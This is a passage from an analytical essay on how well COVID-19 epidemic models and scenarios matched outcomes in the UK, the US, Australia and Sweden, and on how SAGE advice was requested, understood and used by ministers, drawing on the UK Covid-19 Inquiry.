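Nobody can test the figure of 510,000 directly, because people began to change their behaviour before the lockdown and the government then ordered them to. The suppression figures are easier to check. The UK closed its schools and adopted stricter measures than any in the table, yet it had recorded about 40,000 deaths by the end of June 2020, more than the model projected over two years for the most effective package at an R0 of 2.4.

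Some assumptions can also be checked separately. The assumed fatality rate was close to the estimate of about 0.9% outside care homes from a large antibody survey in England that summer. The expected wait for a vaccine, potentially 18 months or more, was too long, since the UK began vaccinating in December 2020. The assumed R0 was probably much too low. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, reran CovidSim and found that it would have forecast the later data well with an R0 of about 3.5, outside the range Imperial tested. A single case leads to about 14 new infections at an R0 of 2.4, and about 43 at 3.5, in the third round of infection about 20 days later.

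On this evidence, much of the error came from an assumption about the virus rather than from the structure of the model. But the rerun is a weaker test than a real forecast, because the researchers already knew the outcome, and it is easier to find a value that fits a known curve than to choose one in advance. Imperial College London publicised the study as showing that the code "produced good forecasts", although the study found that it would have done so with a different R0.

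Rice and colleagues also pointed out that, in the model, adding school closures to some temporary measures increased total deaths, because it postponed infections to a later wave that hit older people. The results published by Ferguson and colleagues show the same pattern. At an R0 of 2.4, the best mitigation package cut deaths by about 49%, but adding school closures lowered that reduction to around 30%, even though the closures lowered the peak. A minister who cared most about hospital capacity and one who cared most about total deaths could have drawn opposite conclusions from the same simulation. The result depended on no vaccine being available before the later wave.

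### The dispute over the code

Imperial did not publish CovidSim's code with the report. After a version appeared, software engineers called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess" (Chawla, 2020, *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*). The critic who called it "horrible" added that such faults are to be expected when scientists write programs without training in software development. A bug could in principle have changed the numbers given to ministers, and outsiders had no way of ruling that out.

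Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher who had co-founded a service for checking scientific code, reran the simulations using the reworked program. Most of his results differed from the published ones by less than 5%, and the conclusions stayed the same. The University of Cambridge pointed out that he had not reviewed the epidemiology. A second team later used the original, unreleased program to reproduce the published results exactly on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but their attempt on a Linux machine failed.

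These checks countered the suspicion that the figures came from bad programming. They could not reveal either kind of scenario error, because a program can produce the same wrong answer every time it runs.

### How small uncertainties grew

The team that reproduced the original results also tested how much the predicted death toll would change if the inputs were slightly different (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021, *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*). They considered 60 of CovidSim's 940 inputs, with advice from Imperial's modellers, and kept the 19 that affected the results most. They gave each of these a plausible range and ran the program about 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

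In the first scenario, R0 was 2.4 and the team's original figure was 8,700 deaths. The average across the new runs was almost double that, and some plausible combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many deaths. The original figure lay near the bottom of the central 68% of results, so roughly five sixths of the results were above it. The inputs varied by about 20% around their averages, while the predicted deaths varied by about 61%, three times as much. In the second scenario, which had a higher R0 and looser controls, predicted deaths varied twice as much as the inputs.

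Three inputs accounted for half the variation in the first scenario and two thirds in the second: how much distancing reduced contacts, how soon people with symptoms isolated, and how long an infected person took to become infectious. The first two concern behaviour and policy, which epidemiologists knew least about in March 2020.

Even these wide ranges did not capture the UK's actual death toll well. Edeling and colleagues found that the simulated epidemic started too slowly, which suggests the virus had arrived earlier than Imperial assumed. They had kept R0 and the thresholds for distancing fixed within each scenario, so their ranges covered only part of the uncertainty. They acknowledged that Imperial's modellers had never claimed their settings would match the coming months. They recommended showing policymakers the whole distribution. In the second scenario, the single published run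 reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while other reasonable inputs led to the same toll in under 200 days.

### Autumn 2020: a worst case that was already out of date

On 31 October 2020, Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England. At the same press conference, Patrick Vallance showed winter scenarios from four modelling groups, which had prepared them for worst-case planning and assumed no further measures. Most scenarios peaked at around 2,000 deaths a day, but the highest, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, passed 4,000. Vallance also showed a six-week projection with an upper limit of about 1,500 deaths a day by early December. Officials corrected that limit to about 1,000 a few days later.

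The lockdown ran from 5 November to 2 December, and UK deaths peaked at under 500 a day in late November. That peak does not refute a scenario that assumed no new measures. But the highest curve was already too high at the beginning of November, before the lockdown could have had any effect. It showed about 1,000 deaths a day when the real number was below 300. The modellers had produced the scenario weeks earlier, and the epidemic had since grown more slowly than it assumed. Anyone comparing the curve with that week's deaths could have seen the discrepancy on the day of the press conference.

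The case for acting rested on more than that curve. *Chapter 5* (2023), the modelling chapter of a technical report by the UK's chief medical officers, points to the combined projections, which showed that hospital admissions in England could match or pass their spring level if policy and behaviour stayed the same. Admissions did pass that level in January 2021, when deaths exceeded 1,200 a day across the UK. By then the lockdown had ended and the more transmissible alpha variant was spreading. The January wave therefore can't show that the October scenarios were right, since they had not included alpha.

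### July 2021: the wave that turned early

Before England lifted most remaining restrictions on 19 July 2021, the modellers' central scenarios showed the country's daily hospital admissions peaking at 1,000 to 2,000 and daily deaths at 100 to 200, no earlier than mid-August. The modellers warned that these figures were very uncertain and depended on how quickly people returned to normal life. Ministers reopened anyway, judging that vaccines had weakened the link between infections and deaths and that a summer wave was better than a winter one.

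Reported cases began to fall around the day of the reopening. Admissions reached about 800 a day in late July and averaged less than 1,000 until late December, while deaths settled at around 100 a day in the autumn. The scenarios were somewhat too high for admissions, about right for deaths at their lower end, and wrong about the shape of the wave, which became a long plateau. One likely reason is that people increased their contacts much more slowly than the law allowed, which would make the error mostly one of assumption. The end of the European football championship, school holidays and a surge in people told to self-isolate may also have reduced infections, and nobody has separated these effects cleanly.

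The day before reopening, Ferguson told the BBC that 100,000 cases a day was almost inevitable. Unlike the scenarios, this forecast had no conditions attached. It was wrong, because cases passed that number only in December, after a new variant had arrived.

For the reopening, modellers also used a method that was easier to check. According to *Chapter 5*, they ran their models forward from each step with several fixed values of R, without claiming to know which was right. As data came in, officials could see which path the epidemic was following. This avoided guessing how people would behave, but it gave ministers no indication beforehand of which path was most likely.

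### December 2021: Omicron

The Omicron variant reached the UK in late November 2021 and spread faster than any earlier one. England introduced its "Plan B", which included working from home, masks and Covid passes. On 11 December modellers at LSHTM published scenarios for a winter with no further measures. The lowest had about 25,000 deaths in England by the end of April, with admissions peaking at just over 2,000 a day. The highest had about 75,000 deaths, with admissions peaking at twice the previous winter's level. A week later the SPI-M-O committee published scenarios with peaks of 3,000 to 10,000 admissions and 600 to 6,000 deaths a day.

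Ministers met on 20 December and decided against new restrictions for England before Christmas, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland tightened their rules. Admissions in England peaked at a little over 2,000 a day around the new year, and daily deaths stayed below 300. The most optimistic LSHTM scenario was close to the peak in admissions, but the committee's whole range was too high. Unlike in autumn 2020, the government had largely kept to the policy assumed in the scenarios, so its response to the warning could not have prevented the predicted wave. Many people did, however, cut their contacts before Christmas.

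The most important error was the LSHTM team's assumption that Omicron was as likely as Delta to put an infected person in hospital. British data released just before Christmas suggested that the risk was at least 50% lower. In models like these, halving the risk of admission halves admissions without changing how the virus spreads. The committee's range would then become 1,500 to 5,000, which includes the actual peak. This correction is rough, but it suggests that the models represented the spread more accurately than the published figures imply.

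Doctors in South Africa had reported milder illness in November, but *Chapter 5* argues that it was impossible to tell whether the UK would see the same, because the two populations differed in age, vaccination and past infection. That is a good reason to doubt the lower figure, but equally to include it as one of several scenarios. When the journalist Fraser Nelson asked why the modellers had not done so, the committee's chair, Graham Medley, replied that decision-makers are mainly interested in situations that require a decision. Scenarios selected in this way are useful for deciding whether to prepare for trouble, but misleading if ministers or the public take them as the full range of what may happen.

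### The American scenarios, checked week by week

The three British episodes are a small and prominent sample. The US Scenario Modeling Hub, like the forecast hubs, kept a fuller record. It ran 16 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022, 14 of them public. In each round, four to nine teams simulated the same four scenarios for three to twelve months ahead. The scenarios typically combined two uncertainties, such as high or low vaccine uptake and high or low transmissibility of a new variant.

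Howerton and colleagues first checked the assumptions. Each question had two assumed values, which were usually meant to bracket the true one. The researchers could compare 19 of 28 such pairs with later data, and in 14 of those the true value fell between the two. They could not check any assumptions about restrictions because they found no detailed enough data on compliance. New variants were the main cause of failure. They overturned the assumptions in 7 of the 14 public rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection, and Omicron made one round obsolete before the hub could release it.

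To judge the models themselves, the researchers then focused on the weeks and scenarios where the assumptions had come closest to reality. They discarded every week after an unexpected variant accounted for more than half of infections, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. For each remaining week, they chose the scenario whose vaccination rates and variant characteristics best matched later measurements. When they could not tell two scenarios apart, they counted both equally. This left about 31% of the combinations of scenario and week. Choosing scenarios by how close their projections came to the actual number of cases, instead of by their assumptions, would have guaranteed a flattering result.

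Even in these favourable weeks, the individual models were badly overconfident. The typical model's 95% intervals contained the outcome only 40% of the time for cases and 42% for hospital admissions and deaths. The hub ensemble's intervals contained it 79%, 80% and 78% of the time, respectively. Howerton and colleagues describe this in their abstract as near the target, which is generous because the intervals missed about one outcome in five, when a 95% interval should miss one in twenty.

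The ensemble did better than its members partly because of how the hub combined their projections. If one team is confident of 100 admissions and another of 500, averaging their numbers gives a narrow range around 300, which neither team believes. The hub instead averaged the teams' probabilities, which in this example gives an even chance of 100 or 500 and therefore a wide range. From the fourth round, it also trimmed the most extreme values.

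In the same selected weeks, the ensemble's error was 39% to 58% lower than that of the naive baseline, but 41% to 104% higher than that of forecasts made four weeks before each date. Neither comparison is entirely fair, because the forecasters usually had much fresher data, while the scenarios had the advantage of being selected afterwards. The scenarios' central projections also identified only 24% of the increases, fewer than random guessing would have.

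Results varied a lot between waves. The hub's worst scores came in the summer of 2021, although its assumptions had covered most estimates of Delta's transmissibility. Vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and people's behaviour changed, and the scenarios had specified neither. The Omicron scenarios were among its best and scored better than the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions. American modellers had started this round with early South African data and had included different levels of severity, which the LSHTM team had not done.

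Howerton and colleagues tested whether the scenarios with the most accurate assumptions also had the most accurate results. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a scenario with worse assumptions, or one that an unexpected variant had made outdated, came closer to what happened, so the ensemble was sometimes accurate even though its assumptions were wrong.

### Can a scenario be wrong?

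Critics object that nobody can falsify a scenario, because modellers can attribute a worse outcome to a new variant and a better one to people heeding the warning. By then the figures have already influenced policy. The economist Charles Manski made a related complaint in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (2020). He used Report 9 as his example of "incredible certitude", meaning exact results that depend on assumptions nobody can vouch for.

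The modellers' own language gave the critics some support. Ferguson and colleagues repeatedly used "predict" in Report 9, including for the 510,000 deaths. *Chapter 5* says that models cannot predict what will happen. But it also lists several conclusions from the reopening scenarios, such as the high likelihood of a large wave as restrictions ended, and says that each was "borne out in practice". Modellers can reasonably take credit for scenario conclusions that prove right, but only if they accept that other outcomes would have counted against them.

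Their main reply is that scenarios exist to compare options. Officials deciding whether to offer a vaccine to children need to know the difference between two simulated futures, and an error that affects both may cancel out. The American hub's scenarios informed such choices, including the 2022 decision to recommend new boosters for a wide range of ages. Ferguson and colleagues found that the ranking of measures barely changed when they varied R0 and the fatality rate.

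This reply works only for some decisions. Suppose a model projects a peak of 2,000 admissions a day for immediate reopening and 1,200 for a delayed one, and the true figures would have been 1,000 and 600. The model correctly shows that delay cuts the peak by 40%. But if hospitals can cope with 1,500 a day, it wrongly shows that immediate reopening would overwhelm them. Report 9's case against mitigation could hold despite a large error of this kind, because the report projected demand for critical care at eight times the available supply. The choice over Omicron was much closer, and ministers needed to know the absolute numbers.

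A comparison can also be wrong. *The coronavirus response* examines the assumptions behind Report 9's charts, which show the epidemic with and without each measure. The gap between the curves for household quarantine, for example, largely follows from the compliance and contact rates that the modellers entered, though it looks like a finding about the measure. Running several models does not help if they all share such an assumption. Observation cannot confirm the gap, just as it cannot confirm other counterfactual estimates, such as the public inquiry's estimate that an earlier first lockdown would have prevented 23,000 deaths.

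Rerunning the original model with the conditions that actually occurred, and nothing else changed, answers the critics most directly, because modellers can't then blame errors on assumptions that didn't hold. Howerton and colleagues recommend this as a complement to their own method, which partly addresses the problem by choosing scenarios on their assumptions alone. A quicker check is to compare the first few weeks of a scenario with what happened, before policy and behaviour have had time to diverge from its assumptions. This would have revealed the error in the highest curve of October 2020. To compare options, researchers can look at places that chose differently, as England and Scotland did in December 2021, although such places usually differ in other ways too.

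These checks work only if somebody can measure the conditions the modellers stated. The American hub put its scenario definitions in a public repository, with numbers for vaccine coverage and variant characteristics. In its early rounds, it also specified how far people would comply with restrictions, but two years later the researchers still had no data to check this assumption.

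## How ministers and officials used the models

The good or harm a model does depends partly on whether ministers understand it and whether anyone questions it in time. Researchers rely on minutes, emails and the testimony of the people involved to learn how governments used their models. The UK's Covid-19 inquiry gathered an unusual amount of all three, and its Module 2 report, published in November 2025, has a chapter on scientific advice. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, praised the advice and saw no need for fundamental change to SAGE. Most of the faults she found were in how the government requested advice, how committees recorded it, and how ministers understood it and described it to the public.

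### Asking the question

SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed to its work. In the first months, no single office decided what they should work on, and questions came from the Cabinet Office's emergencies unit, No 10 and individual departments. Angela McLean, a mathematical biologist who became co-chair of SPI-M-O in late March 2020, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that an official might ask about option A, option B or both, and then do the same for several other policies. Four policies with three possibilities each make 81 combinations, and the modellers had about a week. McLean would ask what decision the official had to make, and whether a different question would help more.

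Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, thought many questions were too detailed for the available evidence. A model will still return a number for such questions as long as each input has a value, so the answer can look more informative than it is. Other requests were so vague that advisers lost time finding out what officials wanted. In the summer of 2020 the government set up a system to sort and track requests, and from December the head of the Covid-19 Taskforce attended meetings of SAGE and SPI-M-O. Wales did not have a formal process until March 2021.

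Modellers also had to guess what the government was willing to do, because ministers had not clearly stated their objectives or "red lines". John Edmunds, an epidemiologist at LSHTM, told the inquiry that SPI-M-O had been slow to model lockdowns in detail. He was unsure whether such radical measures were politically acceptable, so in early March 2020 the modellers spent less time on them than they should have. Such guesses could narrow ministers' choices, because ministers were unlikely to choose a policy that nobody had analysed for them.

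Care homes are a second example. *Scientific Advice at a Time of Emergency. SAGE and Covid‐19* (Freedman, 2020) quotes Ferguson explaining that modellers had assumed care homes would be shielded from infection, because that was government policy. Meanwhile, hospitals moved elderly patients into care homes to free beds, and some of them carried the virus with them. Freedman found no sign that anyone had asked SAGE how this would affect transmission. He concluded that advisers need to talk to politicians early, because these conversations can expose assumptions that neither side has stated.

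### One agreed answer

The UK government wanted a single scientific view partly because Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the swine flu pandemic, had recommended in July 2010 giving ministers "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". SAGE's secretariat therefore wrote the minutes of each meeting as a consensus statement, and the two chairs signed them off.

McLean stressed that a consensus differs from a compromise. Suppose half of a committee expects R to be 0.8 next month and the other half expects 1.4. A compromise would be 1.1, which nobody believes. A consensus could be a statement all the members would sign, such as that they cannot tell whether the epidemic will grow or shrink.

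Graham Medley, McLean's co-chair, estimated that reaching agreement caused a delay of no more than two days, which Hallett considered worthwhile. But if infections double every three to four days, as later estimates suggested for mid-March 2020, they grow by roughly 40% to 60% in two days.

Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who sat on SPI-M-O, objected that SAGE and its sub-groups valued consensus too much and minority views too little. He argued that a single agreed answer gives policymakers too few options and steers them towards one, and said that minority views did not always reach ministers. Leon Danon, a modeller at Bristol, said that researchers from Imperial and LSHTM dominated SPI-M-O. The Business Standard's *Johnson listened to his scientists but was slow to sound the alarm* reported early on that the two centres had "mostly driven government policy". Vallance acknowledged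 that he and his colleagues tended to invite experts they already knew. Agreement is less reassuring when the scientists have similar training and methods.

In March 2020 Ferguson, a leading modeller, went outside SAGE and emailed Ben Warner, an adviser at No 10. According to a questioner at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson confirmed that he would not have done so if he had been satisfied that the government was hearing his views properly through SAGE.

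Departmental officials could observe SAGE's meetings and dispute the minutes, but Hallett could not establish whether they generally felt able to. The Scottish and Welsh advisory groups said in their advice when they had failed to agree, which shows that a committee can seek consensus and still report disagreement. Hallett recommended that SAGE's future minutes give the group's level of confidence, explain the main uncertainties and set out a menu of options. The menu would address Woolhouse's complaint about narrow choices, but a minister would not learn from it whether, say, a quarter of the committee disagreed with the central estimate, or why.

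### What ministers understood

Hallett found that ministers failed to understand the difference between a forecast and a scenario. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, told her that people often interpreted scenarios as predictions, although scientists had not presented them that way. The government used worst-case scenarios to help justify the second lockdown in autumn 2020.

The modellers' documents did not always warn readers against treating worst-case results as a forecast of what was most likely. Imperial College London's *S0029 NPIs summary Imperial Annex 3*, dated 2 March 2020, estimates the effects of social restrictions. It now carries such a warning, but the warning begins "Added for publication", so the version officials first used did not include it, though somebody may have explained the point in person.

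Some ministers also struggled with more basic ideas. In the summer of 2020, Vallance wrote in his private evening notes that Boris Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand" and could not grasp doubling times. A drug that lowers the risk of death from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 cuts it by half in relative terms, but by only 1 in 1,000 in absolute terms. If infections double every week, 1,000 a day become 16,000 a day after four weeks. Someone who expects the first week's increase of 1,000 to repeat each week will predict only 5,000 a day and think there is still time to wait.

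Vallance did not think that Johnson was uniquely bad at this. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, said that many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material. Matthew Keeling, a modeller at Warwick, thought that politicians asked questions far beyond the scope of any model and that modellers often struggled to explain the subtleties and uncertainties.

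SPI-M-O tried to help officials with short explanatory papers and with charts known as "ready reckoners", which compared many policies on one page. In an early version, the horizontal axis showed people's work and leisure contacts, excluding those at school, as a percentage of normal, and the vertical axis showed R. Coloured bands represented different degrees of school opening, and separate panels showed how much contact tracing might achieve. An official could find a combination of policies on the chart and estimate whether the epidemic would grow.

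| Situation in England in 2020 | Work and leisure contacts | Schools | Approximate R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-March | 100% | Open | 2.5–3 |
| After the voluntary measures of 16 March | About 60% | Mostly open | Well above 1 |
| After the lockdown of 23 March | About 20% | Closed | 0.7 |

McLean did not want anyone to take exact readings from the chart. She had drawn a ruler with a "Don't go there" sign on her own copy, because the model could not distinguish the effect of 45% of normal contacts from that of 40%.

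When McLean presented the chart at the hearing, Hallett, who described herself as bad with graphs, noticed that closing schools without other measures would have left R above 2. McLean agreed that closing schools alone would have helped very little. Hallett's questions also revealed that the chart probably did not account for parents who have to stay at home when schools close. Hallett, a non-specialist, found an important result and a likely omission within minutes, but she was able to question the modeller in person and had time to do so.

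McLean believed the explanatory work had made discussion much better informed, although she was judging her own project. Hallett gave her credit for it but concluded that gaps in understanding persisted throughout the pandemic, and recommended preparing a training module on core scientific and modelling concepts that officials and ministers could take at the start of an emergency.

The smaller UK governments relied on cruder estimates at first. Welsh officials took about 5% of the UK's figures. Scottish analysts scaled down a UK-wide Imperial model, which their chief statistician considered good enough for decisions on the first lockdown and on hospital capacity. They had a model based entirely on Scottish data by May 2020.

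### Advice without feedback

SAGE heard little back from ministers, partly by design. Edmunds described Vallance and Whitty as scrupulous about not telling SAGE what ministers had discussed, which protected the scientists from political pressure but also meant they had to guess which decisions their advice had affected. One adviser in Wales said they could tell they had answered a question mainly because officials stopped asking it.

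Ministers were also at a disadvantage because they rarely questioned the wider group of scientists directly. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, set up her own advisory group partly because she and her colleagues could not question SAGE's members directly. Hallett recommended that lead officials regularly tell advisory groups how the government has used their work. If officials do this after a decision, scientists can correct any misreading of their work without knowing beforehand which answer ministers would prefer.

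### "Following the science"

Between 17 March and 17 April 2020, the UK government held 30 press conferences, and speakers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of them. The public could not check what that science was. SAGE's members were officially anonymous until 4 May, and the government did not publish its minutes until 29 May.

Hallett criticised the phrase "followed the science" because it implied that scientists held a single, settled view and that scientific advice alone determined policy, when ministers were also weighing economic, social and practical concerns. It therefore obscured ministers' accountability for their decisions. A minister who tells Parliament "we followed the science" directs its questions to people who had no power to make the decision. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government decision-making, said politicians had used the phrase as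 a "shield". Hallett thought it might also have contributed to the abuse some scientists suffered.

The press conferences added to the confusion. McLean pointed out that scientific advisers stood next to ministers, while nobody represented the other kinds of evidence. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The UK response to covid-19* (2021) found that assessments of the effects on livelihoods, education and mental health were much less transparent than the epidemiology, and that the people making them were less visible.

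Some politicians and officials defended the phrase. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, said that scientists had advised and politicians had then decided. Jason Leitch, a senior Scottish health official, said that the claim had been true. Freedman noted that scientists had generally not contradicted it for the period before the first lockdown. But a minister who accepts all the advice still chooses to accept it, and chooses how much harm to risk on each side.

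Johnson told the inquiry that he had seen the limits of the "mantra" from 28 February 2020, after a conversation with Whitty. If he remembered correctly, his government kept using the phrase at press conferences for weeks after he began to doubt it. Sturgeon explained the position more accurately at a briefing on 23 April 2020, when she said that the science would never be exact and that her government would have to make careful judgements. Hallett preferred "informed by the science", but acknowledged that this still leaves out the other considerations.

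### Deference in spring 2020

One of two parliamentary reports on the early months of the pandemic came from the Commons Science and Technology Committee in January 2021. The committee concluded that the government had been serious about taking scientific advice and had generally followed it, but that the country's results in the first wave were not among the best. It also asked whether advisers had treated practical limits, such as the shortage of tests, as fixed when they could have pressed the government to remove them.

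In October 2021 the same committee and the Health and Social Care Committee published a harsher joint report. They found that scientific advisers had proposed a gradual approach to the first wave, that ministers had adopted it, and that it had led to more deaths than a firmer early policy would have. They saw the consensus between advisers and ministers as a sign of groupthink that had made the UK less open than it should have been to other countries' approaches. Agreement alone is weak evidence of groupthink, since people also agree when the evidence is strong. The MPs' better argument was that British advisers did not seriously consider measures that several East Asian governments were already using.

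Freedman, who had served on the official inquiry into the 2003 Iraq War, saw a parallel with the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. In both cases, he argued, the advice suited the government, so nobody at the top questioned it. People who study expert advice tend to look instead for moments when experts told politicians something unwelcome. In 2002 ministers asked intelligence officials how Iraq might use chemical and biological weapons, and later how to present the evidence to the public. Both questions assumed that the weapons existed. Freedman thought SAGE was able to challenge itself and quick to respond to new evidence, but needed more political involvement early on. One remedy he discussed was a "red team", a group whose job is to find weaknesses in a proposal.

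### Disregard in autumn 2020

By September 2020 infections were rising again, and the prime minister had become much less deferential. According to *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020), the scientists warned on 21 September that infections could be doubling in as little as seven days. At that rate, a three-week wait would multiply them by eight, although the epidemic turned out to grow more slowly. SAGE listed five measures that the government should consider introducing immediately:

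- a "circuit breaker", meaning a short lockdown to bring infections back to a low level;
- advice to work from home;
- a ban on mixing between households indoors at home;
- the closure of pubs, restaurants, indoor gyms and hairdressers;
- online teaching at universities and colleges wherever possible.

The scientists described the evidence on individual measures as generally weak and said that ministers also needed an economic analysis. The next day Johnson announced only one measure from SAGE's list, the advice to work from home, along with a 10 pm closing time for pubs and restaurants. *Fifty-ninth SAGE meeting on Covid-19, 24th September 2020* (2020) records that SAGE estimated R at between 1.2 and 1.5 and repeated that additional measures would be more effective the earlier they began. England's second lockdown started on 5 November.

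On 20 September, Johnson held a "challenge" meeting with scientists who disagreed with the prevailing advice, including Carl Heneghan, a professor of evidence-based medicine at Oxford, and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. McLean said scientists had also recommended a circuit breaker at this meeting and that she did not remember Johnson saying anything in response, according to the news report *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*.

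Hallett cited the meeting as an example of decision-makers actively seeking alternative opinions, which critics had found missing in the spring. The meeting could have been a real test of SAGE's advice or a search for experts who would support a different policy. To tell which, a forum would need to know whether each side answered the other's main arguments and whether the prime minister explained why he found one side more convincing. A red team would have produced a record of this, because it has to say what is wrong with a specific proposal.

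The economic advice was challenged less. A Treasury paper for the chancellor, written for a ministerial meeting that September, described the effects of a circuit breaker as "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly". It did not analyse the economic effects of rejecting one, which could include a longer lockdown later. The Treasury's chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, told the inquiry that there had been too many unknowns to model the overall cost of a lockdown, or of not having one. That was a reasonable explanation for not giving a precise figure, but the uncertainty should also have made the Treasury less sure of its conclusion. Epidemiologists had to defend their assumptions before SPI-M-O and SAGE, but the government had set up no equivalent body for economists.

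Johnson was entitled to reject SAGE's recommendation, but the inquiry criticised him for not settling on a workable alternative. According to its findings, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), he repeatedly changed his mind that autumn and chose measures that SAGE had warned were unlikely to work. Hallett concluded in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that a circuit breaker in September could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe, and might conceivably have avoided it.

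This is a counterfactual estimate, and the evidence from elsewhere in the UK is mixed. Wales introduced a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October, but from August to December it had the highest age-standardised death rate of the four nations. Hallett attributed this to the Welsh government acting too late and relaxing its restrictions too quickly, though opponents of circuit breakers can cite it as a failure. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* cites Scotland, where strict local measures slowed the growth in cases without a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Scotland's example supports early action in general more than it supports a circuit breaker.

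Publishing SAGE's minutes allowed Parliament to ask the prime minister why he had rejected specific advice, which had been impossible in the spring. The minutes of 21 September, published on 12 October, showed that the scientists had put a circuit breaker on their list of measures. On 13 October the leader of the opposition, Keir Starmer, called for one.

### Testimony and hindsight

Most witnesses spoke to the inquiry three years or more after the first lockdown, when they knew what had happened and had reputations to protect. Edmunds partly blamed politicians for the delay in modelling a lockdown. Johnson's recollection of 28 February makes him look more thoughtful than his government's slogan suggested. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's former chief adviser, called the Treasury's analytical capabilities poor, but he had left No 10 after a bitter falling-out. Any of them may be right, and Lombardelli's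 evidence partly supports Cummings, but their statements carry more weight where documents from the time support them.

Vallance's evening notes are valuable because he wrote them before he knew how events would turn out, but they are one tired official's private view of other people. The Science and Technology Committee questioned more than 50 people between March and November 2020 so that later investigators would not have to rely only on memory. Hindsight had less influence on their answers, but many still held the posts they were being asked about and had reason to be careful.

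Minutes show that advice existed and roughly when ministers could have read it, but rarely how much it influenced a decision. In the week Report 9 was published, ministers were also seeing rising hospital admissions in Britain and news of overwhelmed hospitals in Italy, so nobody can say with confidence what they would have done without the model.

Hindsight also affects the inquiry's own judgements. The inquiry knew that a large second wave had followed September 2020, but at the time Johnson was choosing between scientists who disagreed about whether restrictions would do more good than harm. Hallett answered that experts had predicted a second wave from early in the pandemic and that data had greatly improved by September. Her inquiry also relied on modelling. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page records that the head of the UK's statistics regulator wrote to the inquiry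 in February 2026 about how its report had presented that modelling.

### Australia and Sweden

In mid-2021, when Australia still had closed borders and frequent lockdowns, the prime minister and state premiers asked their modellers a much clearer question: how many people had to be vaccinated before they could relax these restrictions? The Doherty Institute in Melbourne led the modelling of different levels of coverage. On 30 July the leaders agreed that lockdowns would become less likely once 70% of people aged 16 and over had two doses, and highly targeted once 80% did.

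These thresholds turned scenarios into a public rule that anyone could check against the daily vaccination figures. The argument continued because the modellers had originally assumed small outbreaks, and by late August New South Wales was reporting about a thousand cases a day. The Doherty team replied that its conclusions still held if testing, tracing and some restrictions continued. New South Wales began to reopen in October, after reaching 70%, while Western Australia kept its border largely closed until March 2022. Because Western Australia had passed the agreed thresholds well before then, its premier had to defend the closure as his own choice.

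Swedish experts had little confidence in Imperial's results. Johan Giesecke, a former state epidemiologist who advised the country's Public Health Agency, publicly dismissed Report 9 as weak and overly pessimistic. Swedish academics using a similar modelling approach projected about 96,000 deaths under the policy then in force. Sweden had recorded fewer than 6,000 by the end of July 2020, partly because people reduced their contacts voluntarily. Scepticism about the model was therefore justified, but that did not prove the policy right. Freedman wrote that summer that Sweden had suffered more deaths but less economic damage than its more cautious neighbours.

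Sweden's official pandemic commission later supported the decision to avoid a lockdown but found that the first measures had been too few and too late. It criticised the government for relying too heavily on the Public Health Agency's assessments. Swedish ministers had deferred to experts much as British ministers had, but the Swedish experts distrusted the models. The countries differed in too many other ways for their death rates to show which used modelling best.

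### The government's response in 2026

The UK government's reply to Hallett's report, published on 25 March 2026, "broadly agrees" with her recommendations (UK Government, 2026). The government has already acted on some of them. The chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will be invited to SAGE from the start of an emergency, normally as observers. Officials have promised to refresh the register of experts and will revise the selection process during 2026. Hallett also wanted regular open calls for experts, but the government describes these only as a "longer-term ambition". It has also drafted plans for a pandemic taskforce to coordinate data and analysis, and tested parts of them in a national exercise in autumn 2025.

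The government promised less transparency than Hallett had asked for. She recommended that governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice at the earliest opportunity, unless they had a good reason not to, such as national security or personal safety. In its reply, the government said that SAGE's papers would be published "as and when appropriate" and as soon as practical, but it made no specific commitment to publish economic advice. It also left future ministers free to consider public opinion when deciding what to release. They could then withhold advice because it would be unpopular or embarrassing, which is when outside scrutiny matters most.

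Hallett made several of the proposals most relevant to modelling in the body of her report, not in its 19 formal recommendations. They covered confidence levels in SAGE's minutes, a menu of options, feedback to advisers, and training in what models can and cannot do. The government replied in detail only to the formal recommendations and will track its commitments on a dashboard. It passed her other findings to "policy teams for consideration", without naming anyone responsible or setting a deadline.

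## How uncertainty was communicated

Baroness Hallett wanted SAGE's minutes to state how confident the scientists were in their conclusions. Three months after she published that advice, the UK's statistics regulator criticised her inquiry for overstating the certainty of a model's estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths in England.

### What a range leaves out

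Modellers usually produce a range by running the model many times with different values for some inputs, within limits that fit the data. They take the middle 95% of the results, which statisticians often call a credible interval. If the model is right, the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. But the model may be wrong, and the interval leaves out uncertainty about anything the modellers held fixed.

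Suppose a model assumes that people would have obeyed an earlier lockdown as fully as they obeyed the real one, and gives an interval of 16,000 to 38,000 deaths. But people might have obeyed less, because fewer of them would have known someone who had died, and the toll might have been 45,000. More data on deaths would narrow the interval without revealing the mistake, so readers would become more confident in a wrong answer. To warn readers, the modellers would have to rerun the model with less obedience or say that they had not tested the assumption.

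### The study behind the 23,000 deaths

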